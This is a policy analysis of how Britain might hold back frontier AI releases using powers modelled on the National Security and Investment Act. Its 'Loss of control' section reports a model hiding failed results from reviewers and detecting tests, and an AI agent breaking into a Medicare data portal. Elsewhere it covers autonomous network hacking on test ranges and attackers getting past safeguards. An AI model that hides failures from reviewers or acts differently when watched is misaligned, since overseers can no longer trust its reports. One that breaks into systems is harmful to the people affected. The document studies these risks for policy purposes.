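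The Bill has moved slowly. The law firm Hogan Lovells expected the government to aim for spring 2026, but the Bill was still at report stage in the Commons in May, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office. MPs carried it over into a new session, and by 12 October it was in the Lords. It was not yet law on 30 November, when the Prime Minister's Office said the government "will pass" the Bill and would table another amendment, on whether the rules should cover government services.

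Even without provisions on AI, the Bill would give ministers new powers to direct regulated organisations to deal with threats to their systems that endanger national security. A water company might, for instance, have to disconnect an AI agent that was interfering with its pumps. Hogan Lovells explains that regulators could also designate companies that regulated services depend on as critical suppliers and give them equivalent security duties. Under the Bill as introduced, the maximum fine was £17 million or 4% of global turnover.

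The government tabled its AI amendment on 19 October, and accounts of it differ a good deal. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* (2026) describes a measure to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed regulations and a consultation to follow. That matches the modest plans Narayan had announced a week earlier, which included ways to report near misses and share lessons from incidents. Smith, by contrast, describes broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and make them run their own tests.

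Both accounts could be accurate. Ministers often take wide powers in a bill for a limited purpose and leave the details to regulations. How much a developer has to do would then depend on those regulations, which Parliament can normally accept or reject but not amend. Smith complained that the clause arrived at the last main stage for amendments and that peers and MPs would have only one real chance to examine it, on 26 October.

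On Smith's reading, the clause would reach developers through their customers. If an energy company ran its maintenance planning on an American model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. So could the publisher of an open-weight model the company had adapted. A developer that no regulated service relied on would presumably stay outside the regime.

This makes the clause an awkward basis for holding back a release. Before a company's first launch, no essential service depends on its model, so the regime would not cover the company. An established developer might already be a critical supplier because of its older models, but it is unclear whether officials could then test a new model that none of its regulated customers had yet used.

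The clause does not appear to let ministers stop a release. Smith, a critic of the clause who would have had good reason to mention a power to ban models, describes only inspection, testing and sanctions for companies that refuse. A month after the government tabled the clause, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the power to stop deployment among the gaps in British law. A national security direction might go further in one respect, by telling regulated services not to use a model, but the developer could still offer that model to everyone else.

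### Government policy at the end of 2026

Labour's earlier plans were more ambitious. Its 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and in the King's Speech that July the government said it would seek to legislate. Researchers soon wrote about the forthcoming frontier AI bill, but it never came. In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government faced an urgent question in the Lords about its decision to disband the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* that this had put ministers under pressure to clarify their AI strategy.

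By October ministers sounded readier to intervene. Narayan told Parliament that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess their own risks, and promised in the Cabinet Office's press release to "legislate wherever necessary". On 30 November the Prime Minister set out four principles, which his office calls guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
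- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham wants other countries to agree to these during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, in what he calls a Manchester Compact. AISI is to publish details of possible international standards before the next G20 meeting. In the meantime, he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluations. The Budget provided another £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

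On 5 December the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, went a little further. According to Business Quarter, she called for independent researchers to have access to advanced models, including open-weight ones, before their commercial release, and compared this to safety assessment in aviation and medicine. She also put worldwide spending on AI at more than £2 trillion a year, compared with £80 million for AISI, a ratio of at least 25,000 to 1.

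Reynolds rejected a legal requirement the next day. Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026) reports that Reynolds thought compulsory independent testing before release would be counter-productive. He worried that Britain might take a legal step and find it had "lost access to the frontier models". He was responding to calls for testing and for laws to slow AI down, but his argument applies even more strongly to a hold, which would add a compulsory wait to the test.

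Reynolds's position is compatible with Burnham's principles as long as developers cooperate. Experts can check a company's work without a law if the company agrees. If it refuses, the government has to choose between the third principle and the access that Reynolds wants to protect. Business Quarter notes that Burnham has not ruled out introducing protections before the international talks finish, though Reynolds's reasoning would count against doing so unless other countries acted too.

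Reynolds's position is harder to reconcile with the October clause, at least as Smith describes it, since both concern compulsory tests. Ministers might say that the clause protects essential services from their suppliers, whereas Reynolds objected to a general duty to test every frontier model before its release. An American developer whose model runs in British power stations may see little difference between the two.

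### Why a British hold might backfire

According to Constantin, Reynolds sees much of the AI race as competition between the United States and China. If the leading developers are in those two countries, a British law would not slow the race. It would only change what a company had to do before selling in Britain, and the company might launch elsewhere first or stay out of Britain. In Reynolds's view, a country that regulates AI but has no AI companies is no better off than one with plenty of companies and no regulation.

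Smith makes the same point about dependence, arguing that Britain has no developer of general-purpose models of its own, so British organisations need American and Chinese models to keep up with attackers. Smith's example is a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use. Someone found the flaw in October using tools from OpenAI.

On this view, a hold could make Britain less safe. Suppose an American developer launches a model much better at finding software flaws, and a British review takes 30 working days. For six weeks, criminals in other countries could use the new model to look for weaknesses in British systems, while the people defending those systems had to use older models. A fast exemption for trusted defenders would shorten the wait for large organisations, but a small firm with one IT manager would probably not be covered.

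Constantin, citing the Guardian, reports that officials also fear AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created. AISI would then know less about the most dangerous systems than it does under the voluntary arrangement, unless a new law could force American companies to hand those systems over.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Developers want British customers, which gives Parliament some leverage. Suppose a developer earns 4% of its revenue in Britain. Leaving would cost it that 4% every year, while waiting six weeks to launch one model there would cost at most 6/52 of 4%, or about 0.5% of a year's revenue, and probably much less, because most customers would keep paying for the previous model.

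On money alone, then, the developer should wait. It might still leave the UK if it expected other countries to copy the British rule, or if it did not want to show a foreign government its unreleased models. Frequent launches would also add to the cost of waiting. With four launches a year and a six-week wait for each, the British version would be out of date for almost half the year.

### How often companies have kept models out of Britain

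The best evidence on withheld models is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers checked whether each release reached the EU and the UK later than the United States, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

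They found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Smith cites these figures as evidence that regulatory friction is already slowing British access. The report's other results are more reassuring for Britain, which never had to wait for the model then ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of model ability. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web app of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, though businesses there could already use the model through the API.

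Meta delayed or withheld about 15% of its releases in the UK and 26% in the EU, more than any of the other three companies. Delays generally became less common over time, and the researchers found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026.

The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases, or 82%, mainly to regulation. They attribute nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. The 68 cases seem to cover both markets, because 7% and 11% of 375 come to about 26 and 41. If the 82% held for Britain alone, regulation would be the main reason for delaying or withholding just under 6% of releases there. The UK share may be lower, because the researchers judged regulatory barriers to be greater in the EU.

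Most of these barriers came from data protection law, especially its rules on training models with personal data. Products that handle images, sound or live video seem to have faced more trouble than text products. For example, OpenAI's video generator Sora, which was not one of the language models in the study, launched in late 2024 but was still unavailable in Britain and the EU the following January (Fortune, 2025).

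Britain and the EU are useful to compare because their data protection laws are broadly similar. The researchers think the EU had more delays because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If so, companies may hold back releases as much because of uncertainty as because of strict rules. A British hold with firm deadlines and a clear test might therefore drive away fewer developers than a vague one, although it would probably drive away the most in its first year or two.

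The researchers also found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays, a finding Figueiredo (2026) highlights in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*. This is only mildly encouraging for supporters of regulation, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months of the study, and the authorities could not enforce them until August 2026, after the study had ended.

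The report can't show how developers would respond to a hold. Companies seldom publish their full reasons for a delay, and one short of computing power might blame a regulator instead. The percentages also give a minor update the same weight as a flagship model. Above all, none of the rules in the study made developers wait for permission. A hold would delay every model it covered unless the developer filed early or postponed its launch everywhere. The 7% figure therefore probably understates the share of covered releases that would reach Britain late, and it is little help in estimating how many would never be released there.

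### Britain can lose access without a hold

Reynolds's warning assumes that Britain can keep its access if it doesn't legislate. That is doubtful, because the access is voluntary and any party can end it. In September, AISI lost access to some new American models at the White House's request, even though Britain had no testing law. Narayan told Parliament in October that ministers had been working with the developers and the American government "to retain access".

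Ordinary users face the same risk, as the US block on Fable showed. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI point out that US export controls also led Anthropic to withdraw the restricted version of Mythos. They suggest that US national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

Supporters of a hold can therefore argue that Britain is giving up control over releases in return for access it cannot count on. Opponents can reply that the September episode ended after 17 days because it was a diplomatic problem, which ministers could solve by talking to Washington. If a British statute had caused the refusal, Parliament might have had to change the law before the models came back.

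Much would depend on whether the American government saw a hold as a safety check or a trade barrier. A British review that ran alongside the American one, and used its results where possible, would add little delay and give developers less reason to stay away. If the British review began only after the American one ended, British users would get each model weeks after American users, which is the outcome Reynolds fears.

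## What could take the place of voidness when a model is released

A buyer owns shares only because the law recognises its ownership, so the law can void a purchase without anyone having to find or seize anything. A model release doesn't depend on legal recognition, because people who have downloaded the weights can still run the model even if the law declares the release void.

Retrospective validation has no real counterpart either. Validating a release would at most spare the developer a penalty, because users would already have the model.

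A developer depends on the law for some of what it gains from a release, such as its right to payment, and Parliament could take that right away. Parliament could also punish the developer, order it to switch the model off, or regulate the companies that deliver the model to users.

| Sanction | Hosted model | Open weights | Before or after the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unenforceable access contracts | Puts revenue at risk | Almost no effect, since downloads are usually free | Before, as a deterrent |
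| Turnover-based fines | Strong if the developer has British assets | Weak if it has little money | Before, as a deterrent |
| Criminal liability for directors | Strong for people in Britain | The same | Before, as a deterrent |
| Withdrawal order | Stops further use | Removes the original file but not the copies | After release |
| Duties on cloud providers and app stores | Closes the main routes to users | Closes the main download sites | Before, if they must check for clearance |

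### What it took to unwind the Newport deal

Even when a completed deal is valid, the business secretary may be able to reverse it. In July 2021 Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese parent company, raised its stake in Newport Wafer Fab, a semiconductor factory in south Wales, from 14% to 100%. The Act was not yet in force, so Nexperia needed no clearance. But the call-in power covers deals completed since November 2020. The business secretary called in the deal in May 2022 and that November ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86% of the company, the share it had added.

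Nexperia sold the factory to the American chipmaker Vishay for $177 million. This sale needed its own review, and the government's list of decisions, *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022), includes a separate order on the purchase of the factory's parent company, Neptune 6, by Vishay's subsidiary Siliconix. The sale was completed in March 2024, 32 months after Nexperia took full control of the factory.

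The process was slow, but it worked because there was one factory with one owner, and another company wanted to buy it. Nexperia could not keep a copy of the factory, but it could keep whatever its engineers had learned there. The government made the order partly because of concerns about technology and know-how, which a forced sale protects less well than it protects a building.

Model weights are purely information. Suppose 100,000 people have downloaded a model, and a minister manages to identify them all and orders them to delete it. If 99.9% obey, 100 people still have copies, and any of them can post the model online again.

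The developer also loses control over how people use those copies. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers got around the safeguards on hosted models about half the time when they had ten attempts, but the developer of a hosted model can repair a weakness or close an attacker's account. With open weights, users can sometimes strip out the safeguards within minutes, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models*, and the developer cannot put them back. A review of open weights would therefore need to test what the model can do without its safeguards.

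### Making access contracts unenforceable

The closest substitute for voidness would be a rule that a developer cannot enforce contracts for access to an uncleared model. Britain already has a rule like this in finance. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a firm that does regulated business without authorisation generally can't enforce the resulting agreements against its customers. The customers can recover what they paid and claim compensation for their losses. A court can let the firm enforce an agreement if that would be just and equitable, which serves some of the same purposes as retrospective validation.

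The rule would matter most for large AI contracts. A bank paying £5 million a year for access to an uncleared model could stop paying and demand a refund. This would give the developer's investors and lenders a reason to ask about clearance before launch.

The rule would have much less effect when people pay £20 a month, because few of them would go to court for a refund, and it would have no effect when they use a free version. A developer could also run the model at a loss for a while to win customers. If its business contracts were governed by Californian law and sent disputes to Californian courts, British customers might struggle to rely on the rule.

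Voiding the licence for open weights could backfire. The developer earns nothing from a free download, so it would lose no payment. The licence may also forbid certain uses, and making it unenforceable could remove those limits. Parliament could instead provide that an uncleared licence gives users no right to copy the weights. But the developer would normally be the one entitled to sue them, and it chose to give the weights away.

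### Fines based on turnover

A fine can deter a release of either kind if it is large enough and the developer thinks it is likely enough to have to pay. Suppose a developer with a worldwide turnover of £40 billion would gain £500 million by launching before clearance. The Act's 5% cap would allow a fine of £2 billion. A developer that cares only about money would be deterred if it saw more than a one-in-four chance of paying the maximum fine, because a quarter of £2 billion is £500 million.

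The government would easily detect the offence, since developers announce their launches, but collecting a fine could be harder. A developer with British customers and bank accounts would risk losing business or money in Britain if it refused to pay, but American courts generally do not enforce other countries' fines.

The campaign group ControlAI proposes a higher maximum in its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft law to ban superintelligent AI. Companies could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For the developer with a turnover of £40 billion, the maximum would be £4 billion.

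A continuing offence could also bring a daily fine of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover, or about £5.5 million here. The Act allows a larger fine of up to 0.1% of annual turnover, which would be £40 million, for each day a business breaks an order.

Daily penalties suit hosted models, because the developer can stop the penalty by switching the model off. They make little sense for published weights, because the developer can take down its own file but can't end the release. Deterrence would then depend entirely on the fixed penalty. That might do little to deter a small laboratory, because a company with £3 million in assets can't pay a £10 million fine, let alone compensate the victims of a serious attack.

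### Criminal liability for directors

Directors may worry more about prison than about a fine that their company would pay. Under the Act an officer can be guilty through neglect, and *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, a note by the law firm Kingsley Napley, explains that this can include an officer who did not know about the offence. A similar rule for AI would give directors a strong reason to check for clearance before launching a model, whether hosted or open.

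ControlAI's bill would go much further, setting a maximum sentence of life imprisonment for developing or operating superintelligent AI. It would also treat anyone partly responsible for another person's offence as having committed it, unless they could prove a defence based on what they intended and could have known.

It would be difficult to bring the people responsible to court. Extradition from the United States generally requires the conduct to be a serious crime in both countries, and launching a model without British clearance would not be a crime in America. Britain has no extradition treaty with China. An American executive could probably avoid trial by staying away from Britain, and might accept that inconvenience.

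The threat would be much more serious for people who live in Britain. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the police could easily arrest some of the people who decide when Google's models launch. Other developers may have only sales staff or researchers in Britain, and a manager there with no say over the launch could hardly be guilty of neglecting to stop it.

### Ordering a developer to withdraw a service

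A government can stop a hosted model quickly if the developer obeys. In June 2026, the United States ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models on 12 June, three days after launching Fable 5 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*). Two days before the shutdown, somebody had published a claimed way around Fable's safeguards. Access began returning on 1 July after the Commerce Department lifted the controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

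The episode also shows how an order can have wider effects than intended. The directive covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, and Anthropic would have had to separate them from Americans on a shared cloud service. Instead, it switched the models off for everyone, including the Americans whom the directive allowed to use them. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality.

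A British order would probably depend on where customers are, which is easier to check. Developers already offer some models only in certain countries. Some users would disguise their location, but most businesses would not.

If a developer ignored an order modelled on the Act's, the minister could ask a court for an injunction. Breaking an injunction is contempt of court, which can lead to prison.

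Withdrawal still cannot undo harm that users have already done, and a rival may already have collected enough of the model's answers to train an imitation. The order also hurts honest customers. A hospital or water company that relied on the model would need time to replace it, but the danger would continue during any delay the minister allowed. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) argues that the American action should change how Britain thinks about using overseas models in critical infrastructure.

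A withdrawal order for an open-weight model would remove the developer's own download page but not the copies held by others. ControlAI's bill includes a harsher remedy. A court that convicts a developer must confiscate the model, including its weights and backups, and normally order their destruction. This would come close to voidness if the developer had kept the model to itself, because the developer would lose the thing it hoped to profit from. But if the weights were public, the developer could download the model again.

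### Duties on cloud providers, app stores and download sites

Voidness works partly because lawyers, lenders and later purchasers check for clearance to protect themselves. The companies that distribute AI models have no such reason to check, but Parliament could give them one by penalising those that distributed an uncleared model. Developers would then need clearance in practice to reach the public, and the rule would work before any harm occurred.

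App stores are the easiest to regulate. Apple and Google run the stores nearly all British phone users rely on, and both companies have large businesses in the UK. But users could still open the model's website in a browser, and business customers connect through an API.

Cloud providers could do more, because most developers need large amounts of computing power to serve the public. ControlAI's bill would require designated providers to record who uses their computers, how much computing power each customer uses and, as far as the provider knows, for what purpose. All providers would have to report any suspicion that a customer was breaking the law. These duties concern the development of superintelligence, but a similar register could help officials find an uncleared service.

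The ownership and location of data centres complicate such a duty. Researchers at the University of Oxford point out that foreign cloud companies own and operate most of the computing infrastructure in British data centres, and that those companies or their governments could make it unusable. A developer can also serve British users from computers in Ireland or Virginia. A duty that applied only to data centres in Britain would be easy to avoid, so it would have to cover any provider that delivered the model to customers in Britain.

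It is also hard to catch people running open weights by regulating the cloud. A separate ControlAI proposal would require licences for cloud services and data centres with a capacity above 10^17 operations a second. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 10^15, so the threshold equals about 100 of them. A server with eight H100s can run many large open-weight models, and it has less than a tenth of that capacity.

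For open weights, the better target is the site that hosts the files. Requiring Hugging Face and similar platforms to check that a model has been cleared before publishing it would keep an uncleared release from most people who might want it. It would do little to stop a determined criminal, who could get the file from an obscure site or from another person.

Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, can already ask a court to make payment firms, app stores or internet providers cut off a service that breaks the Act's rules. A similar power over AI would put pressure on a developer that had no British office and ignored ministers.

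### How the Act reaches people abroad

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 reaches foreign buyers mainly through what they are buying. Clifford Chance's *The UK National Security & Investment Act* (2021) warned businesses before the Act took effect that it could cover purchases of overseas companies and assets. But such a company or asset must have some connection with the UK, and different parts of the Act require different connections:

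| Part of the Act | Connection with the UK |
|---|---|
| Review of a foreign company's sale | The company operates in the UK or supplies goods or services to people there |
| Orders about conduct abroad | The person is a British national or resident, an organisation formed under British law, or someone doing business in the UK |
| Demands for information sent abroad | The same as for orders, or the person has bought or is buying a company or asset with a UK connection |
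| Criminal offences | No extra connection, whatever the offender's nationality |

The last row comes from section 52 of the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets a prosecutor bring a case in the UK even if the buyer signed all the documents abroad.

But section 52 does not widen the duties themselves. A foreign buyer commits the offence of completing without approval only if the target's activities in the UK made the purchase notifiable, and a person can break an order only if it applies to them.

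Even for acquisitions, voidness, the Act's strongest sanction, may lose force abroad. It works best when the target is a British company, because British law decides who owns its shares. If the target is a Delaware company with customers in Britain, an American court might apply Delaware law and treat the purchase as valid.

A hold on a model's release would need some connection to the UK other than an acquisition, because a developer launching a model acquires nothing there. The obvious one is supplying the model to people in the UK, and section 7 of the Act already uses similar words for foreign companies. That test would cover an American developer with British subscribers. It might also cover a Chinese laboratory whose weights British users can download for free, though orders like the Act's could not bind a laboratory that did no business in the UK.

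Parliament could instead use the test of harm to the UK that Caputo and colleagues suggested. They meant it as a constrained emergency power, and warned the government against claiming too much authority abroad. The test would extend the law to the Chinese laboratory but give officials no practical way to make it comply.

### What a hold in one country would achieve

If a hosted model is on sale everywhere except Britain, a hold can protect British organisations from the model's failures but not from foreign criminals who use it. The hold would be more useful if developers responded by delaying the launch everywhere. Caputo and colleagues hope for a "London Effect", in which a well-designed British law influences what companies do abroad.

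Developers seem more likely to apply a British rule worldwide if it is a safety standard than if it is a hold. If Britain required a better safeguard, a developer might find it cheaper to build one version for the whole world. A hold creates no such saving, because the developer can sell the finished model in America while the British review continues. Anthropic applied the American directive worldwide because it could not easily separate the users it covered from the rest, but under a hold based on location, a developer could usually separate British users.

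A developer cannot, however, keep open weights out of Britain. A download site could block British visitors, but anyone abroad could send them the file. To protect Britain, an order would therefore have to stop the developer from publishing the weights anywhere. The Act's rules on conduct abroad suggest that Parliament could give ministers this power over a company that does business in the UK. But using it would let a British minister decide what an American company may publish in America, and the American government would surely object.

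A developer might also respond by moving. In 2024 NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, the American government's review of open models, warned that restrictions on publishing weights could drive investment and talent to more permissive countries and slow research, including AI safety research. Britain would suffer both harms even if the weights were released elsewhere.

### The developers a British hold would miss

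An order worded like the Act's could bind Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which all have offices in London and customers in Britain. Ministers could threaten their British revenue and property, and some of their senior staff live here. Representatives of all four gave evidence to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in October. The committee goes too far in describing the American and Chinese companies that develop most leading models as beyond the UK's jurisdictional reach.

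Some Chinese companies are also within reach of British enforcement. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, sells cloud services and consumer goods in Britain. DeepSeek appears to have no comparable British business, and its weights are available to anyone. The committee notes that Chinese developers increasingly publish open weights, which are easy to adopt.

A hold would therefore be weakest against some of the developers that most need checking. *Can open-weight models ever be safe*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes how DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models soon after another developer had published a similarly capable one, but did not present comparable safety evaluations. British law would also be hard to enforce against an anonymous group that leaked stolen weights, or a hobbyist abroad who retrained a public model to make it more dangerous.

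Supporters can reply that a partial hold is still useful if the developers it covers usually reach each dangerous ability first. AISI's figures suggest that they do, at least in cyber security, where open-weight models lag by several months. Defenders could use those months to repair their systems, provided the hold still let them use the best models.

Caputo and colleagues recommend that the government offer free evaluations and safety certification to developers of open-weight models, as an incentive for those beyond the reach of any sanction. A small laboratory that wants business customers might accept, because a certificate from AISI could help it win their trust. But a laboratory that expected to fail the tests would have little reason to apply.

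## Whether national security is the right test

Reviewers would need a ground for refusing to clear a model release. According to the UK government's *Report on the National Security and Investment Act 2021*, ministers can use the Act's powers only to protect national security, so they cannot block a deal because it would lead to job losses or weaken competition. The Act does not define national security.

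### Why Parliament left the term undefined

BEIS declined to define "national security" in its 2018 draft, which stressed that security risks change constantly. It did say that national security goes beyond defending the realm and covers "all genuine and serious threats to a fundamental interest in society", including terrorism and cyber-warfare. But it also wrote that national security is not the same as the national interest or the public interest. The quoted description could cover a great deal of harm from AI, but the distinction from the national and public interest excludes some of it.

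Several MPs wanted the Bill to be more exact. TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 1* records that Labour's Chi Onwurah tried at committee stage to list factors the minister "may" have regard to when assessing a deal. A Conservative, James Wild, asked why the clause used "may" and not "shall". The question was fair because a minister could ignore an optional list, while a compulsory one would give buyers more grounds for a legal challenge.

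The Bill left committee without amendment, according to Parallel Parliament's *National Security and Investment Bill* (2021). MPs returned to the question on 20 January 2021, when they debated two similar amendments, each with an open-ended list of factors. Both had cross-party support, but neither made it into the Bill. Linklaters' *UK’s National Security and Investment Bill proceeds unscathed*, a law firm's note, summarises the Foreign Affairs Committee's concerns that leaving "national security" undefined would make decisions less transparent, could expose them to political influence, and would create uncertainty for investors.

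Those who wanted to amend the bill to define national security had less support from expert witnesses than it seemed. In TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 3*, an MP cites Sir Richard Dearlove, a former head of MI6, in favour of a definition. But Kinnock, who had put the question to Dearlove, says in *National Security and Investment Bill* that the question was about defining critical national infrastructure. Another witness, David Offenbach, approved of leaving national security undefined because a close definition makes it hard to decide what it covers, but then said he would like a definition that dealt with research and development.

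The Conservative MP Bob Seely called the Bill's idea of security "extraordinarily narrow" without tests for the public interest, slavery and human rights, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 22 contributions to the National Security and Investment Bill 2019-21*. In the Lords, Holmes, in *National Security and Investment Bill*, asked for a broad definition, though narrower than in countries that had worried about yoghurt producers. Defining national security would have forced Parliament to choose between these views. Leaving the term undefined avoided that choice and let ministers respond to unforeseen threats.

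The government still prefers not to list every circumstance in which national security is at risk. Mondaq's *National Security and Investment Act* explains that the government's May 2024 statement again does not do so, which protects the government's ability to intervene.

An open-ended test is easier to accept in the Act than it would be in a hold on model releases, because most changes of control have nothing to do with security. But nearly every new frontier model is better than the last at writing software, and so probably at attacking it. If "a risk to national security" were the only test, officials could find some basis for examining almost any new model.

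### Three risk factors, and a release with no acquirer

The Cabinet Office statement of May 2024 gives ministers three risk factors to weigh: the target, the acquirer and the degree of control.

Target risk concerns the company or asset itself. Baker McKenzie's *UK government issues updated guidance on the use of its powers* (2024) describes two kinds of harm that the minister may consider. An acquisition may disrupt critical national infrastructure or put government and defence assets at risk, including through supply chains and dependency. It may also erode British military, intelligence, security or technological capabilities by enabling hostile actors to build threatening capabilities.

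Acquirer risk is the risk posed by the buyer. According to Bird & Bird's *FDI* (2024), officials look at, among other things, whether the buyer is or has been under British or foreign sanctions for activity that suggests a security risk.

Control risk concerns how much power the buyer gains. Linklaters' *The UK government updates the NSIA guidance* explains that a low level of control reduces the overall risk even when the other two factors are high. The minister can also count control that builds up through several investments in one sector or supply chain.

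A reviewer could adapt all three factors to a model release, but would need to add a question:

| Factor | Question about an acquisition | Nearest question about a release |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Could someone use this company or asset to harm national security? | What could someone do with this model that they could not do before? |
| Acquirer | Is this buyer likely to do so? | Are some of the likely users hostile? |
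| Control | How much control does the buyer gain? | Can users only send requests, or can they copy and alter the model? |
| None | No equivalent | Could the model cause serious harm that nobody intends? |

Control is the easiest to adapt, because someone who downloads the weights gains far more of it than a customer of a hosted service.

The question of whether the acquirer poses a risk changes more. In a small release to named companies, officials could still check each recipient. In a public launch, they already know that some users would be dangerous, but not which ones. If 5 million people use a model and only one in a million would attack a power station given the means, the users include five potential attackers.

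A security test could still apply to a public release, which has no acquirer, but it would be less selective. BEIS expected most acquirers to have no intention of undermining security, so officials can clear many sensitive deals because the buyer is harmless. They could not clear a public release on that ground, and their decision would depend on what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold.

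The last row shows the main gap. The Act's factors all help officials judge whether somebody might misuse what they have acquired, but none covers whether the thing acquired might do damage by itself, because assets such as factories and patents don't act on their own.

### Cyber attacks and weapons

A security test suits cyber attacks best. AISI's recent results show the kind of evidence a reviewer would have.

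The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, covers Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. AISI built its recent ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than the network that Claude Mythos Preview beat in April, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in.

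OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

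The conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team defended the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Thesis9 rightly warns that the result does not show that a user of the public version could break into a real company.

How much these conditions matter depends on the kind of release. Testing without safeguards is realistic for open weights, but for a hosted model, a reviewer would also need to know how often the safeguards fail. Real networks have defenders, though not every network has good ones.

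A minister could easily have used these results to justify a full review on security grounds. The National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The threat already extends beyond simulations. Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that there was evidence AI had assisted an attack that forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

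Help with weapons fits the test equally well. A model that could guide a terrorist group towards a biological weapon would help hostile actors build a capability that threatens the country, which is very close to the second harm in the 2024 statement. The minister would not need to know which group might use the model.

### Loss of control

It is less clear that national security covers an AI system that acts against its developer's wishes. AISI's directors raised this danger with the Prime Minister on 29 November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which was published at his request the next day.

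The letter is mainly about AI companies using AI to build their next models. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that AISI thinks the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". AISI also warned that current safety techniques have significant limitations and no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

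*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives more of the letter's evidence. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. AISI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers and suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs. If models can often detect tests, good behaviour before release is weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards.

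A serious loss of control could threaten what BEIS calls a fundamental interest in society. It could also cause the first harm in the 2024 statement, since shutting down a power station does the same damage whether an AI agent or a foreign state does it. In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal. Few people would have doubted that this was a security matter if a foreign intelligence service had done it. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thinks a similar attack on Britain is "likely, if not inevitable" (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

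But the second harm in the statement requires hostile actors, and a malfunctioning agent may not involve any. A developer could argue that ministers were using a law about hostile actors to deal with a product defect. I expect the government would win that argument if the likely damage were to the electricity grid, but would have more trouble if it were to one company's files.

Evidence is a bigger problem than vocabulary. A minister deciding on one model would need evidence about that model, but De Zoete and Burnikell described an industry-wide trend, and they were highly uncertain about it.

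### Harm to children, consumers and workers

National security is a poor test for some harms from AI, even widespread ones. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) lists several that are already happening. People use AI to make sexualised deepfake images of women and girls. Some AI systems profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, while others flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause or scan faces in public without consent.

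Nobody would normally call these harms national security threats. Even Grok's millions of sexualised images did not endanger infrastructure or defence, so a national security test would give reviewers no grounds to stop them.

BEIS separated security from the public interest, and that separation would disappear if every serious social harm counted as a security risk. The minister might still call such a harm a security risk, because BEIS's phrase about a fundamental interest in society is broad enough for the minister to try this.

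### What a security test gains and costs

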